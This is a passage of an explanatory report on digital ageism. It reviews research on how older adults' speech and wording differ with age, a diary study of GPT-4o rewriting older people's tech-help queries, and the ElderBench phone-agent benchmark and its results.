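# Digital ageism in AI systems: how language and speech models handle older adults' ways of communicating

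## What digital ageism means and how speech and writing change with age

Digital ageism is age-related stereotyping, neglect or disadvantage that digital technology contains or makes worse. One example is a job website whose menu of graduation years goes back only to 1980. Another would be a voice assistant that keeps getting a 78-year-old woman's words wrong. This report is about what happens when older adults, meaning people of about 60 and over, speak or write to machines. Two kinds of software process most of this language. Speech recognition turns speech into text. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language.

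Companies mostly build and test language and speech models on clear, fluent instructions, but many older adults do not talk that way. Researchers have not fully established how many speak differently, how much their speech differs, or whether age is the reason.

### What the term covers

The usual definition of ageism comes from the World Health Organization (WHO), whose *Ageing* (2025) describes it as stereotypes (how people think), prejudice (how they feel) and discrimination (how they act) towards others or themselves on the basis of age. It can affect young people too. WHO's *Global Report on Ageism* describes ageism in institutions' rules, in dealings between people, and in people's views of themselves, as when a man of 70 decides he is too old to learn to use a new phone. The Older People's Commissioner for Wales uses "compassionate ageism" to mean well-meant efforts to protect older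 people that end up restricting them.

Chu, Nyrup and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Ageism*, defined digital ageism as age bias in technology such as AI. *Age-related bias and artificial intelligence*, a review that maps the existing research, reports that this bias can occur in data, in models and in how organisations use systems, and that the prevalence of digital ageism is unknown.

Digital ageism doesn't require anyone to dislike old people. A speech recogniser may do badly on older voices because its makers had few recordings of them. The same term is also used for chatbots that portray older people as frail or confused, and for low use of AI among older adults. These three things are different and need different evidence. For example, a survey showing that few people over 70 use chatbots doesn't show how well chatbots understand the ones who do.

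### Two accounts of where it comes from

Chu and colleagues explain the persistence of digital ageism with a four-part loop of representation, design, technology and allocation. The loop can be traced from the stereotype that older people are unwell and bad with technology. Designers who believe this leave older people out of research and testing, and when they build for older people, they make health monitors rather than anything enjoyable. The resulting data cover few older people, and a disproportionate share of those are ill. These data lead to more health products, older adults find little else worth having, and the gap in access and use widens. The next round of data then covers few older people again, which makes the stereotype seem more accurate.

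In speech, a similar loop would start with few older adults using voice assistants. Companies would then collect few recordings of older voices, so the assistants would mishear the older adults who tried them, and those people would give up.

The loop is plausible, and there is evidence for some of its links. Chu and colleagues cite a survey of 17 European countries in which 52% of people aged 65 and over did not use the internet. They argue for the loop as a whole but do not measure it, since they do not follow any product through every step. They also acknowledge that a growing number of older adults are using technology, which should weaken the loop if scarce data drive it.

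Stypinska (2022), in *AI ageism*, argued that the word "bias" shrinks the problem to a technical fault, and proposed five connected forms of "AI ageism" instead. Each has an everyday example:

- Age bias in algorithms and datasets. The company Yoti trained software that guesses a person's age from a face on people aged 13 to 60, and its errors were largest for those between 50 and 60.
- Prejudice among the people who build AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the 22-year-old head of Facebook at the time, said in 2007 that "Young people are just smarter".
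- Absence from the public discussion of AI. A company's fairness policy names race and gender and forgets age. Chu and colleagues searched 146 documents on AI ethics and found that 34 mentioned ageism, and that only 12 gave it any context, often a sentence or two.
- Harm to older people as a group, including those who never touch the system. Employers could aim job adverts on Facebook at chosen age groups, so a 55-year-old might never see the vacancy.
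- Exclusion as users. A voice assistant in a health app works less well for older patients. Stypinska raises this as a risk that needs research and does not present it as a finding.

Skewed datasets and the exclusion of older people as users are the parts of the scheme most directly relevant to language. The scheme is more useful for identifying kinds of ageism than for deciding whether a particular system is ageist, because its definition includes practices that "might have" unequal effects, and it is hard to think of a system that this wouldn't cover. *AI Ageism* (Stypinska, 2024) later reported preliminary support for the scheme from Germany, Spain, Britain and the Netherlands, but it is a short conference summary and gives no figures.

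### What age does to language, and how much

Ageing weakens some language abilities more than others. Healthy older adults keep their vocabulary and often know more words than young adults. In *Multiple Solutions to the Same Problem*, a study of sentence comprehension, 24 people aged 66 to 82 averaged 17.0 on a vocabulary test, compared with 13.3 for 24 people aged 18 to 30.

Retrieving words becomes harder with age. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which older adults had more tip-of-the-tongue moments and used more pronouns where a noun would have been clearer. They also had more trouble working out the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its context, which can make a term like "sync" in a settings menu hard to understand. Some of older adults' slowness with words may come from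 knowing more of them. *Recognition Times for 54 Thousand Dutch Words* mentions the possibility that a larger vocabulary takes longer to search.

*Age-Related Differences in Resting-State Functional Connectivity Predict Specific Patterns of Speech Disfluency* (Nakamura, Zhang and Diaz, 2026) estimates the size of these changes from the speech of 252 healthy native English speakers aged 20 to 81. All of them told the story of a wordless picture book, and about two thirds also answered the question "What do you like about where you live?" A trained coder then marked every disfluency (pauses, repetitions, self-corrections and drawn-out sounds). The table multiplies the estimated difference per year of age by 50 to compare a typical 75-year-old with a typical 25-year-old.

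| Measure | Difference at 75, compared with 25 |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary score (average 55 out of 66) | no reliable difference |
| Accuracy in naming pictures (average 72%) | no reliable difference |
| Time to match a digit to a symbol (average 1.5 seconds) | about 0.7 seconds slower |
| Repeating digits backwards, a test of working memory (average 7.3 out of 16) | about 1 point lower |
| Animals and supermarket items named against the clock (average 49) | about 7 fewer |
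| Silences of more than a second, per 100 words | about 0.9 more |
| Repeated words, per 100 words | about 0.3 more |
| Self-corrections, per 100 words | about 0.3 more |
| Filled pauses ("um", "you know"), per 100 words | about 1.3 fewer |
| All disfluencies together | no reliable difference |

Processing speed drops a lot with age, but speech barely changes. Half a century adds roughly one long silence every 120 words. The t values that Nakamura and colleagues report imply that age accounts for only about 2 to 4% of the variation between people in each of the four speech habits that differed with age. Weaker mental control did not explain the changes. Older participants did worse on a standard test of it, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, but their scores did not predict how often they paused, repeated or corrected themselves.

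Kwak, Liberman and Cho (2025), in *Age distribution of speech duration measures in healthy individuals*, found similarly modest shifts in 290 people aged 15 to 90 who described pictures online. If their coefficients are read as changes per year of age, a 50-year increase in age corresponds to about three more pauses a minute, an average pause a tenth of a second longer, and four percentage points less of the recording spent talking, after adjusting for sex, education and the choice of picture. Pitch and loudness also become less steady with age, and listeners hear more roughness and breathiness in the voice.

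Studies that compare people of student age with people of pension age tend to find more differences. *Automated lexical and acoustic analysis of young and older healthy adults* (Cho, Nevler and colleagues, 2020) compared one-minute picture descriptions from 37 people aged 52 to 89 and 76 people aged 18 to 22. The older group used more pronouns and fillers, fewer nouns and more familiar words, paused for longer and spoke in shorter stretches. The poster reports significance levels but no effect sizes, so it shows the direction of the differences but little about their importance. *Automated Measures of Syntactic Complexity in Natural Speech Production* (Agmon, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) found fewer complex sentences among older speakers. It shares several researchers with the 2020 study and its groups are almost identical, so it looks like a second analysis of the same recordings and should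 probably not count as independent confirmation.

*A corpus analysis of patterns of age-related change in conversational speech* (Horton, Spieler and Shriberg, 2010) examined conversations from more than 300 speakers aged 17 to 68. Older speakers talked more slowly and used more filled pauses. However, their utterances were longer and their vocabulary more varied, the opposite of what Cho and colleagues concluded from picture descriptions.

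The task is a likely cause. *A Methodological Approach to Quantifying Silent Pauses, Speech Rate, and Articulation Rate* reports that healthy speakers pause longer when telling a personal story than when describing a picture. In one version of the task in *The pressure to communicate efficiently continues to shape language use*, younger adults stumbled more. The listener also matters. In *Real-World Language Use With Familiar Versus Unfamiliar Interlocutors* (Luo, Debelak and colleagues, 2020), 61 young and 48 older adults carried recorders for four days. The older adults used simpler grammar than the young adults when talking to friends and family, but equally complex grammar when talking to their partners.

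All of these studies recorded speech. Typed messages have no audible pauses or tremor, and the studies do not show whether the same habits of wording appear in typing.

### What looks like age and may be something else

Most of these comparisons test people of different ages once, at about the same time. That design cannot distinguish ageing from a cohort effect, a difference that comes from when people were born and what they grew up with. The drop in filled pauses shown in the table may well be a cohort effect. Nakamura and colleagues trace it to phrases such as "you know" and "like", which their younger speakers used more, and today's 25-year-olds could still be saying "like" at 75.

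Recording the same people as they age deals with much of this problem. Beier, Chantavarin and Ferreira (2023), in *Do Disfluencies Increase With Age?*, analysed 325 interviews with 91 people aged 20 to 94, each interviewed at several points in life. With age, people spoke more slowly and repeated more words, but they did not say "um" or correct themselves more often. Beier and colleagues conclude that age itself is not a strong predictor of disfluency, and that individual traits such as speaking rate predict it better. This is the best evidence here on the effects of ageing itself, and it calls for caution about any claim that older people speak haltingly because of their age.

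The effects of education can also be mistaken for effects of age. In many countries older people had fewer years at school, and schooling affects how people describe things to strangers. The participants in Nakamura and colleagues' study averaged 17 years of education, so the results show how age affects healthy, well-educated people and may understate the differences a company would find among its customers. Where a regional dialect is fading, older residents are the ones who still speak it, so a speech recogniser's errors on the dialect will look like errors caused by age.

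The effects of age and hearing are hard to separate, even in careful studies. *Age-Related Differences in Lexical Access Relate to Speech Recognition in Noise* compared younger and older groups with hearing in the normal range and similar vocabulary, working memory and education. The older group's hearing was still about 5 decibels worse on average, and they recognised words more slowly. A person who mishears a spoken prompt will give an odd answer, which would look like a language problem in a log of the conversation.

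Unfamiliarity with technology also affects how people communicate. A person of any age who doesn't know the words "Bluetooth" or "media volume" has to describe the problem instead. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), far fewer older participants had used a language model before (9 of 74, compared with 47 of 56 younger ones). If the older group wrote worse instructions, it would be nearly impossible to tell how much was due to age and how much to lack of practice.

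Older adults also differ widely from one another. Knoeferle and colleagues describe research on spoken dialogue systems in which some older users chatted to the machine as if it were a person and didn't follow its lead, while others gave short commands and followed its script. A system designed for a single type of older user will suit one of these groups and annoy the other.

### One request from start to finish

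*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, for phone agents, which are models that carry out instructions by tapping, swiping and typing on a smartphone. One of its requests, collected from older adults in China, is "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." Any listener would know what to do, but a machine can go wrong in four places.

If the person speaks the request, it must first be transcribed. The recogniser might transcribe "low" as "slow", which would make the request seem to be about playback speed. Or the speaker might pause after "The sound", and software that treats a second of silence as the end of a turn would pass on only those two words. The slopes above suggest roughly how often age would cause this. Since the request is nine words long, a 75-year-old would add one additional long silence in about every thirteen such requests,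 assuming people pause when talking to phones as they do when telling stories. That is a nuisance rather than a barrier, though some people pause much more than average.

Even with a perfect transcript, the system must then interpret the sentence, which describes a situation but contains no instruction. Zhan and colleagues class it as indirect speech, separate from under-specified requests, which leave out information needed to carry them out. A model may treat the sentence as a question and reply with an essay on hearing loss. It may also misidentify "the sound", which could be a phone call, a video, the ringtone or a hearing aid connected to the phone.

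A system can understand a request and still take the wrong action. Phones have separate volume controls for calls, media and alarms, so an agent that raises the ringtone volume during a video will appear to succeed without helping the user. If the volume is already at its maximum, or the sound is going to a headset in another room, adjusting the volume won't solve the problem.

The reply is the easiest part to overlook. The user can't hear a spoken confirmation at the old volume, and she may not understand "Media output increased to 80%," even though it is accurate. A short question, such as whether she means the call or the video, would correct several of the earlier mistakes, and older users seem to benefit from this sort of help. Knoeferle and colleagues cite an experiment with a smart-home assistant in which early, task-specific prompts helped older users adapt to what the system could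 do, while the timing of the prompts made no difference to how younger users spoke to it.

But nothing in the sentence is specific to old age. A 25-year-old on a noisy bus could say the same thing and get the same useless essay.

### What counts as proof

To show that a system works better for one age group than another, a study needs comparable tasks from younger and older people. It also needs a way to tell whether the system fails because the language is hard to process or because the task itself is difficult.

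Suppose a phone agent fails more often on requests from older volunteers than on a standard test set. The difference may have nothing to do with age, because engineers wrote the test set for a machine, so the comparison is between volunteers and engineers. Adding younger volunteers would fix that problem, but younger and older people may still ask for different tasks, and changing an accessibility setting buried in menus is harder than checking the weather, however the request is phrased.

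Researchers can test whether wording causes a system to fail by rewriting each request to be short and explicit, keeping the goal and the phone the same, and running the system again. If it succeeds more often, the original wording was an obstacle. An equal gain for younger people's requests would mean that the obstacle was everyday speech in general. Only a larger gain for the older group points to a problem with older people's language in particular, and education, hearing and experience with the technology could still explain the difference unless the study measures them.

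That standard is demanding, and studies that don't meet it are still useful. A study of older adults alone can show that a product fails them, which is reason enough to fix it, whether the cause is ageing or when they were born. But the cause matters for predicting whether the gap will last. A gap caused by unfamiliarity with technology should shrink as people who grew up with smartphones reach 70, while one caused by slower access to words will remain.

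## Older adults describing technical problems to a language model

People who ask for technical help often have to describe a problem without knowing what the things involved are called. In *Empowering Older Adults in Digital Technology Use with Foundation Models*, Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026) collected 57 such requests from 27 people aged 60 to 87 and tested whether a language model could turn them into questions that are easier to answer.

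### What people wrote

For up to eight weeks, participants sent the researchers any question they had about a phone or tablet, by email, text message or WhatsApp. The only reward was the help they received in reply. Each participant sent only about one question a week, and many explained in interviews that they asked relatives first and wrote to the team if that failed. The team then recruited people who help older adults with technology, and these helpers passed on transcripts of their exchanges. Seventeen of the 27 older participants joined the study through a helper.

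Both routes favour hard cases. Relatives had already dealt with many of the easy questions, and helpers may be more likely to pass on messages that took effort to understand. The collection therefore shows what difficult requests look like, but not how often older people write them.

The messages ran from 5 to 223 words, with a median of 65, and covered 34 apps. Only nine included a screenshot. Sharifi and colleagues found four recurring traits:

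- Verbosity (9 queries) means so much detail that the main problem is hard to find. An 80-year-old man who wanted to get rid of clickbait on his start screen also described another person's computer, her different favourites and a mix-up over Facebook accounts.
- Over-specification (12) means details that have no bearing on the problem. A 60-year-old woman who couldn't download a statement of her phone payments explained that her son was away and needed it for his employer.
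- Under-specification (13) means that relevant information is missing. A 62-year-old woman couldn't understand what people were saying in a YouTube cooking video. She might have needed subtitles, a translation or more volume.
- Incompleteness (24) means that the reader lacks the context to make sense of the message. A 61-year-old woman came back to her phone and found "it's blown up so huge I can't move it", but the message doesn't explain what "it" was.

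The counts add up to 58 because a query can have more than one trait. The last two traits, which together make up 37 of the 58 labels, are hard to tell apart because both involve leaving out something a helper needs. The researchers also decided the labels through discussion and did not measure how often two people labelling separately would agree, so the individual counts are less reliable than the general pattern.

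Some participants also used unusual words. One called voice commands "tongue", and another described a locked phone as "power going off". Sharifi and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in verbal ability may have contributed, but they did not test participants' memory or word-finding, and never having learned the terms would lead to the same wording.

### From a complaint to a solution

The researchers gave the queries to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, between December 2024 and March 2025. A series of prompts took it through four steps:

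1. GPT-4o reads the query and asks up to three follow-up questions, or none if it has enough information.
2. It receives the answers. The researchers took these from the diary conversations and entered "I do not know" when a conversation contained no answer.
3. It rewrites the query as one or more questions clear enough to paste into Google.
4. It gives a single solution in short steps.

The prompts for the last two steps tell the model to answer "I don't know" if it is less than 90% confident.

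One query came from a 66-year-old woman who wanted to watch her "wolf utubes" with her phone or iPad held sideways, but the picture had stopped turning. The first step produces two questions: what kind of phone she has, and whether the same thing happens outside YouTube. The answers are that she has an iPhone and doesn't know whether it happens elsewhere. The rewritten query is how to turn off Portrait Orientation Lock on an iPhone. The solution is to swipe down from the top-right corner, tap the button with a lock on it and turn the phone.

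Sharifi and colleagues put this case in their prompts as an example for the model to follow, so it shows the intended behaviour and is not a test result. It also shows that "rewriting" can include diagnosing the problem. The woman never mentions a lock, but the rewrite identifies it as the cause, which leaves only the location of the button to look up.

GPT-4o did less well on a query from the test set, in which a laptop user complained that a document would occasionally slide off the right of the screen. It asked reasonable questions about the make, operating system and application, and the user answered MacBook, macOS Ventura, and Word among others. Its rewrite began "Why does my laptop screen slide off the right occasionally", which used none of these answers. The experts' version named macOS Ventura and made clear that a window was moving, not the screen.

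### The results on 48 queries

Of the 57 queries, 51 made sense without a screenshot and had a known solution. Three of those served as examples in the prompts, which left 48 for the test. Experts compared each proposed solution with the one that had solved the problem in the diary study.

| Question used | Where the solution came from | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
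| Original | Google | 35.4% | 2.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Google | 68.8% | 22.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o rewrite | GPT-4o | 68.8% | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| OS-Atlas rewrite | Google | 35.4% | 10.4% | 54.2% |
| OS-Atlas rewrite | OS-Atlas | 10.4% | 10.4% | 79.2% |

Google searches led to a correct solution for 33 of 48 queries when GPT-4o rewrote them, up from 17 without the rewrites. This is a large gain, but the sample is small, so the true success rate with rewrites could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%.

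GPT-4o's own solutions were correct as often as the Google searches succeeded. Google had the easier test, because a search succeeded if a correct solution appeared anywhere among the top results, while GPT-4o had one attempt. Some of GPT-4o's errors were about where to tap. For example, it told a user to cancel a Lyft ride through "Ride History" in a menu instead of the "Trips" button at the bottom of the screen. An experienced user would probably find the button, but someone following the steps one at a time could get stuck.

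OS-Atlas is a smaller model designed to find and operate buttons on a screen. In this test it received only text, so its 10.4% result is weak evidence about what small language models can do for older users.

### What produced the gain

The rise from 35% to 69% may not be due to older people's wording alone, because wording was only one of several things that changed between the two conditions.

The rewrites contained more information than the original messages. If a person mentioned her iPhone only when answering a follow-up question, the search improved because of that answer. The study didn't test GPT-4o rewriting a query without the answers, or receiving the original message and the answers without rewriting anything. Either test would help separate the benefit of asking questions from the benefit of rephrasing.

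The baseline is also unusually weak because participants wrote their messages to a researcher or a relative, not to a search engine or a chatbot. Few people of any age would paste a 65-word explanation into Google. The same woman might have typed "iphone video won't turn sideways" and found the answer immediately.

For someone using a chatbot, the more relevant baseline is how well GPT-4o answers the original message, which the results table doesn't include. However, according to the abstract of one version of the paper, rewriting raised solution accuracy from 46% to 69%, in addition to improving Google results. The 46% is probably GPT-4o's success rate on the original queries, although the results section of that version doesn't include the figure either. If so, GPT-4o could solve nearly half of these difficult queries without rewriting, and the whole procedure helped a chatbot user with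 about 11 more of the 48, which is a worthwhile improvement but smaller than the 16 more for a Google user.

Finally, the researchers developed their prompts on queries from the same small collection they used for the test, so the results could be somewhat better than they would be on new queries.

### What readers thought

Sharifi and colleagues ran two further tests with people. In the first, 48 adults with a median age of 28 read original queries and their rewrites. They reported understanding 65.8% of the originals and 93.7% of the rewrites. The 31 participants with experience helping others with technology understood the original queries no better than the rest did.

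The design favours the rewrites in two ways. Readers saw only the 33 rewrites that experts had already judged correct, which excluded the failures. They also always saw the original first, so they already knew something about the problem when they read the rewrite. Showing half of them the rewrite first would have dealt with this. Another difficulty is that readers themselves reported whether they understood, and a rewrite can be easy to understand but ask about the wrong thing, as the faulty laptop question does.

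The number of ratings is also unclear. If 48 people each rated five pairs, there would be 240 ratings of each kind, but the published counts and percentages imply about 160, so some participants apparently rated fewer than five.

In the second test, 34 adults aged 60 or over (median age 72) judged the follow-up questions and the solutions. They said they could answer 79.8% of the questions and could maybe answer another 10.0%. They said they could follow 81.6% of the solutions and could maybe follow another 13.1%. The abstract's figures, 89.8% and 94.7%, are higher because they count every "maybe" as a success.

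These participants judged questions and instructions for other people's problems. They did not have to find the answer on a malfunctioning phone or carry out the steps, and they saw only correct solutions. They were also fairly skilled, with a median score of 62 out of 70 on a questionnaire about using mobile devices. Those with lower scores were less confident that they could follow the solutions, so the results would probably be worse for people who need the most help.

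### Other people leave things out too

The diary study collected no queries from younger people, so it cannot show that the four traits are more common in old age. Later researchers can easily overlook this limitation. For example, Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier paper by the diary study's team to support the claim that older adults use more fragmented and ambiguous language than younger users when asking for technical help.

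Evidence from other groups suggests that leaving out information is common. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied three junior researchers in engineering and computing fields who used a deep research agent, a system that searches for sources and writes a long report. They compared the first and last versions of 203 questions that the researchers had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the first version lacked information that the last one contained. Of those 176, 37% lacked a precise technical term, even though the researchers worked in technical fields.

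Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean online communities, without selecting people by age. A typical question, about part of a ceiling hook, was "How do I remove this?" When the researchers replaced each question with an explicit version, GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano's rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. The explicit versions were clearer, but they often also added information, such as the name of the video game in a screenshot.

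This evidence doesn't rule out that older people's requests are harder than other people's. All three collections over-represent difficult questions, so their percentages can't show which group's requests are vaguer. The diary study did this through its recruitment, Wen and colleagues chose questions that people had to reword, and Choi and colleagues removed questions that strong models could already answer.

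*For those who don't know (how) to ask* (March 2024) is an earlier proposal to build a dataset of questions from "digital newcomers", drawing on a decade of one-on-one tutoring. It attributes their difficulty to unfamiliar words and concepts. This explanation doesn't depend on age, and it fits the diary examples at least as well as ageing does.

### A synthetic dataset of older people's questions

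Because real queries are scarce, Sharifi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 514 artificial ones, each paired with a rewritten version. The dataset is called STAQ in one version of the paper and OATS in another. It contains 154 under-specified queries and 120 for each of the other three traits. Two experts on ageing and technology reviewed a sample of 50 queries and rated 40 as likely to have come from an older adult.

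That tests whether the queries match the experts' idea of an older adult. The prompt specified the "conversational style typical of older adults", including hesitations, and GPT-4o produced queries about "this tablet thingie" from a granddaughter and "that zoom thing" for a church meeting. A real participant, by contrast, had worked out that the apps built into a phone can't be removed but will still run after being "stripped of updates". A company that tested its assistant only on the artificial queries would be relying on a rather stereotyped picture of its older customers.

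A more practical problem is that the rewrites can add details missing from the original queries. In one of the artificial queries, Facebook "is not working like before" and the user wants to know how to make it normal. The rewrite is a question about how to return to an earlier version or earlier settings. That is a guess, since the person might have lost a password or dislike a new layout. The examples that GPT-4o had to imitate contain similar additions. In one, the original query is about an iPad that won't load websites, and the rewrite adds an iPhone with the same problem, presumably because the user mentioned it later in the real conversation. A model trained on pairs like these, without the conversation in between, would learn to fill gaps with plausible details when it should ask the user.

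### Getting a model to ask

Missing information was the most common trait, so recognising an older person's style will often not be enough. A model could interpret "wolf utubes" correctly, but the user may not have said whether the phone is an iPhone. This makes follow-up questions the most promising part of the procedure, although the study doesn't measure their effect separately.

Language models don't reliably ask for clarification unless someone tells them to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When the prompt told them to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the majority of the ambiguous ones. When it only told them to answer, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie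 conclude that models often detect an ambiguity without revealing it. However, many of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, which weakens the evidence that they detect ambiguity but not the finding that they rarely ask about it.

Newer models vary much more in how often they ask. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models simulated office tasks with a piece of information missing and a tool for asking the user about it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two models that asked did so, on average, almost halfway through the work. In a separate set of tasks where the goal was unclear, the researchers supplied the missing information at fixed points. The success rate was 40% without it, 78% when it arrived a tenth of the way through and 44% when it arrived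 halfway. The numbers of tasks were small, but the results support asking first, which the diary study's procedure also does.

Asking users more questions does not always help. In *LHAW* (2026), the collection from which Gulati and colleagues drew their tasks, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, while Gemini models often asked too little. The most common fault was combining several questions into one. These studies used simulated users, who never get tired or confused by a question. The studies also do not show how newer models would handle the diary queries, which Sharifi and colleagues have not made public.

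Five of the eight follow-up questions in the diary paper's examples ask what device or operating system the person has. An assistant built into the phone could look this up and instead ask about things only the user knows, such as what she was trying to do and what she saw when it went wrong.

The woman with the wolf videos could also check whether the system had understood her. Sharifi and colleagues did not ask older adults to assess the rewrites, partly because the difficulties that made the original queries unclear might also make the rewrites hard to judge. That worry is reasonable for a phrase like "Portrait Orientation Lock". But only she knows what her phone is doing, and she could easily answer the question "Does the picture stay upright when you turn your phone sideways?"

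## Phone agents given instructions in older people's own words

A phone agent taps the buttons itself, whereas the language models in the diary study gave advice that the person still had to carry out. This could help someone who gets lost halfway through a list of steps, but a misunderstood request can lead to a wrong payment or a message to the wrong person.

Zhan and colleagues tested phone agents with ElderBench, a benchmark of 249 instructions from 28 people in China aged 59 to 84. The instructions cover 20 Android apps and include "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it."

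### What people asked for

The researchers interviewed participants about what they did on their phones, explained what a phone agent was, and asked what they would want one to do, especially where they found the phone difficult. They gave participants no task list or sample commands. The interviews produced 251 instructions, two of which the researchers dropped as invalid. Most of the rest concerned everyday services (such as shopping, transport and payment), contact with other people, or phone settings.

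Zhan and colleagues gave each instruction one of five labels:

- Under-specification (95 instructions, 38%) would cover an order for a taxi with no destination.
- Indirect speech (48, 19%) only hints at the action, as the complaint about the sound does.
- Clear and explicit (44, 18%) means that the person names the action directly.
- Referential ambiguity (32, 13%) relies on words like "this", as in "Add this number to the blacklist." An agent has a fair chance only if the number is on the screen when it starts.
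- Disfluency or correction (30, 12%) covers repetition, hesitation and changes of mind.

Disfluency is the smallest group, which fits the modest effects of age on fluency described earlier. It may be undercounted, though, because a request that was both hesitant and vague could get only one label.

*Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) uses a scale of indirectness that runs from "Open the window" through "Can you open the window?" and "I wish we had some fresh air" to "The air feels stuffy." The complaint about the sound belongs near the indirect end. About 11 of the 48 indirect requests in ElderBench contain no verb for an action the phone could perform.

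### Compared with a standard benchmark

Zhan and colleagues compared the older participants' requests with the instructions in *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 201 phone tasks. The paper's examples include setting a weekend alarm for 8:25 with a named ringtone and the vibration off. None of the instructions was indirect, disfluent or dependent on a word like "this". They averaged 88 characters after translation, compared with 16 for the older participants' requests, and 2.8 action verbs, compared with 1.3.

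Much of that difference comes from the tasks. Kong and colleagues told their annotators to design long, complicated tasks for MobileWorld, and 62% of the tasks involve more than one app. But the older participants also gave less detail for each action. Dividing the average instruction length by the average number of verbs gives about 13 characters per verb in ElderBench and 31 in MobileWorld.

Not all of MobileWorld's instructions are explicit either. The annotators deliberately removed essential information from 45 of its tasks. For example, the agent might have to email "Kevin" when his address is nowhere on the phone.

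The larger problem is that this comparison can't isolate age, because the older people were talking in an interview while the annotators were writing test items. People who build agents for the general public already expect vague requests. *Me-Agent* (2026) and *MVISU-Bench* (2025), neither of which is about older people, both include examples. The first describes users who leave out the app ("I want to listen to music") or say "order my usual", and the second has a category of vague instructions such as "I'm hungry".

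The ElderBench requests are also far shorter than the diary messages. The diary participants were writing to a person about something that had gone wrong, while the ElderBench participants were saying what they would want a machine to do. People's wording evidently depends a great deal on whom they are addressing and why, so neither collection can represent how older people write in general.

### Live apps and recorded apps

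ElderBench has two parts, and the scores make little sense without knowing how each one works.

In the live part, the agent attempts 130 tasks in 15 apps on a simulated phone. It chooses each action based on the current screen, and continues until it marks the task finished or reaches the limit of 25 steps or 120 seconds. A second model then judges whether the task succeeded, using the final screen, a sample of the earlier ones and the app that is open.

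The second model is Qwen3-VL-Flash, which is also one of the nine models being tested. Zhan and colleagues checked its verdicts on one agent, AutoGLM, by hand and agreed with 93% of them. They don't report checking its verdicts on the two Qwen models, one of which has the best live score.

The time limit may also matter more than the step limit. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 8 seconds a step, so it would run out of time after about 15 steps. GLM-4.6V averaged 13 seconds, so it would complete only nine. Some tasks may therefore have failed because the model was too slow.

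The recorded part has 119 tasks in five apps: Alipay, WeChat, Gaode Map, Taobao and Ctrip. Giving an experimental agent access to real payments and private messages would be risky, so annotators carried out each task themselves, usually by several routes, and the researchers merged the recordings into a map of screens and permitted actions. The agent succeeds if it reaches the end of the task and every action matches one on the map. A tap may miss by up to 50 pixels.

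This is a strict way to mark agents. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) criticises the older practice of matching agents against a single recorded route, because it ignores other valid routes and an agent's ability to recover from a mistake. Recording several routes helps with the first problem but not the second. An agent that chose a permitted action nine times out of ten would complete only 35% of ten-step tasks, even if it could easily have corrected every slip on a real phone. Scores on under-specified requests are probably lowered most. If someone asks for milk, the annotator has to pick a shop and a brand, and an agent that sensibly picks another may be marked wrong for leaving the recorded routes.

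### The scores

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed. The recorded scores of GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL-Flash and the live score of Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS are calculated from the other two figures in the same row.

| Model | All 249 tasks | Live (130) | Recorded (119) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 49.8% | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 47.4% | 76.2% | 16.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 45.4% | 68.5% | 20.2% |
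| UI-Venus-1.5 | 41.4% | 50.8% | 31.1% |
| AutoGLM | 36.5% | 51.5% | 20.2% |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 32.5% | 53.1% | 10.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.7% | 43.8% | 14.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 23.3% | 33.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 22.9% | 40.0% | 4.2% |

Zhan and colleagues stress that no model passed 50% overall, but that figure depends heavily on the mix of live and recorded tasks. Six of the nine models completed more than half of the live tasks, and the best completed three quarters. Overall scores would have been higher with fewer recorded tasks. The researchers warn against attributing the gap between the two parts to the marking alone, since the apps and tasks differ too.

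The scores also don't show that older people's language is the difficulty, since scores of around 50% are common on phone benchmarks that have nothing to do with age. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 50.3% of tasks. Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS was tested in both ElderBench and MobileWorld, possibly in different versions, and scored far higher on the older adults' live requests (53.1%) than on MobileWorld's ordinary tasks (26.3%). Presumably this is because turning up the volume is easier than completing a task across three apps, however clearly the longer task is worded.

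### Rewriting the requests

To see how much the wording mattered, Zhan and colleagues compared 100 of the instructions, chosen in the same proportions as the full collection, with short, explicit versions. They checked every rewrite and revised ten. AutoGLM and Qwen3-VL-Flash then attempted both versions of each instruction from the same starting point.

With the 100 tasks rewritten, AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61 and Qwen3-VL-Flash's from 23 to 46. Chance is very unlikely to explain either rise, but the true gain could be anywhere from about 12 to 34 percentage points. AutoGLM still failed 39 of the rewritten tasks and Qwen3-VL-Flash 54, so unclear wording was far from the only obstacle.

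Zhan and colleagues conclude that "linguistic mismatch is a substantial failure source", but their breakdown by category makes it hard to tell what kind of mismatch is responsible. The gains in the table are in percentage points.

| Original wording | Tasks | AutoGLM successes | Gain | Qwen3-VL-Flash successes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
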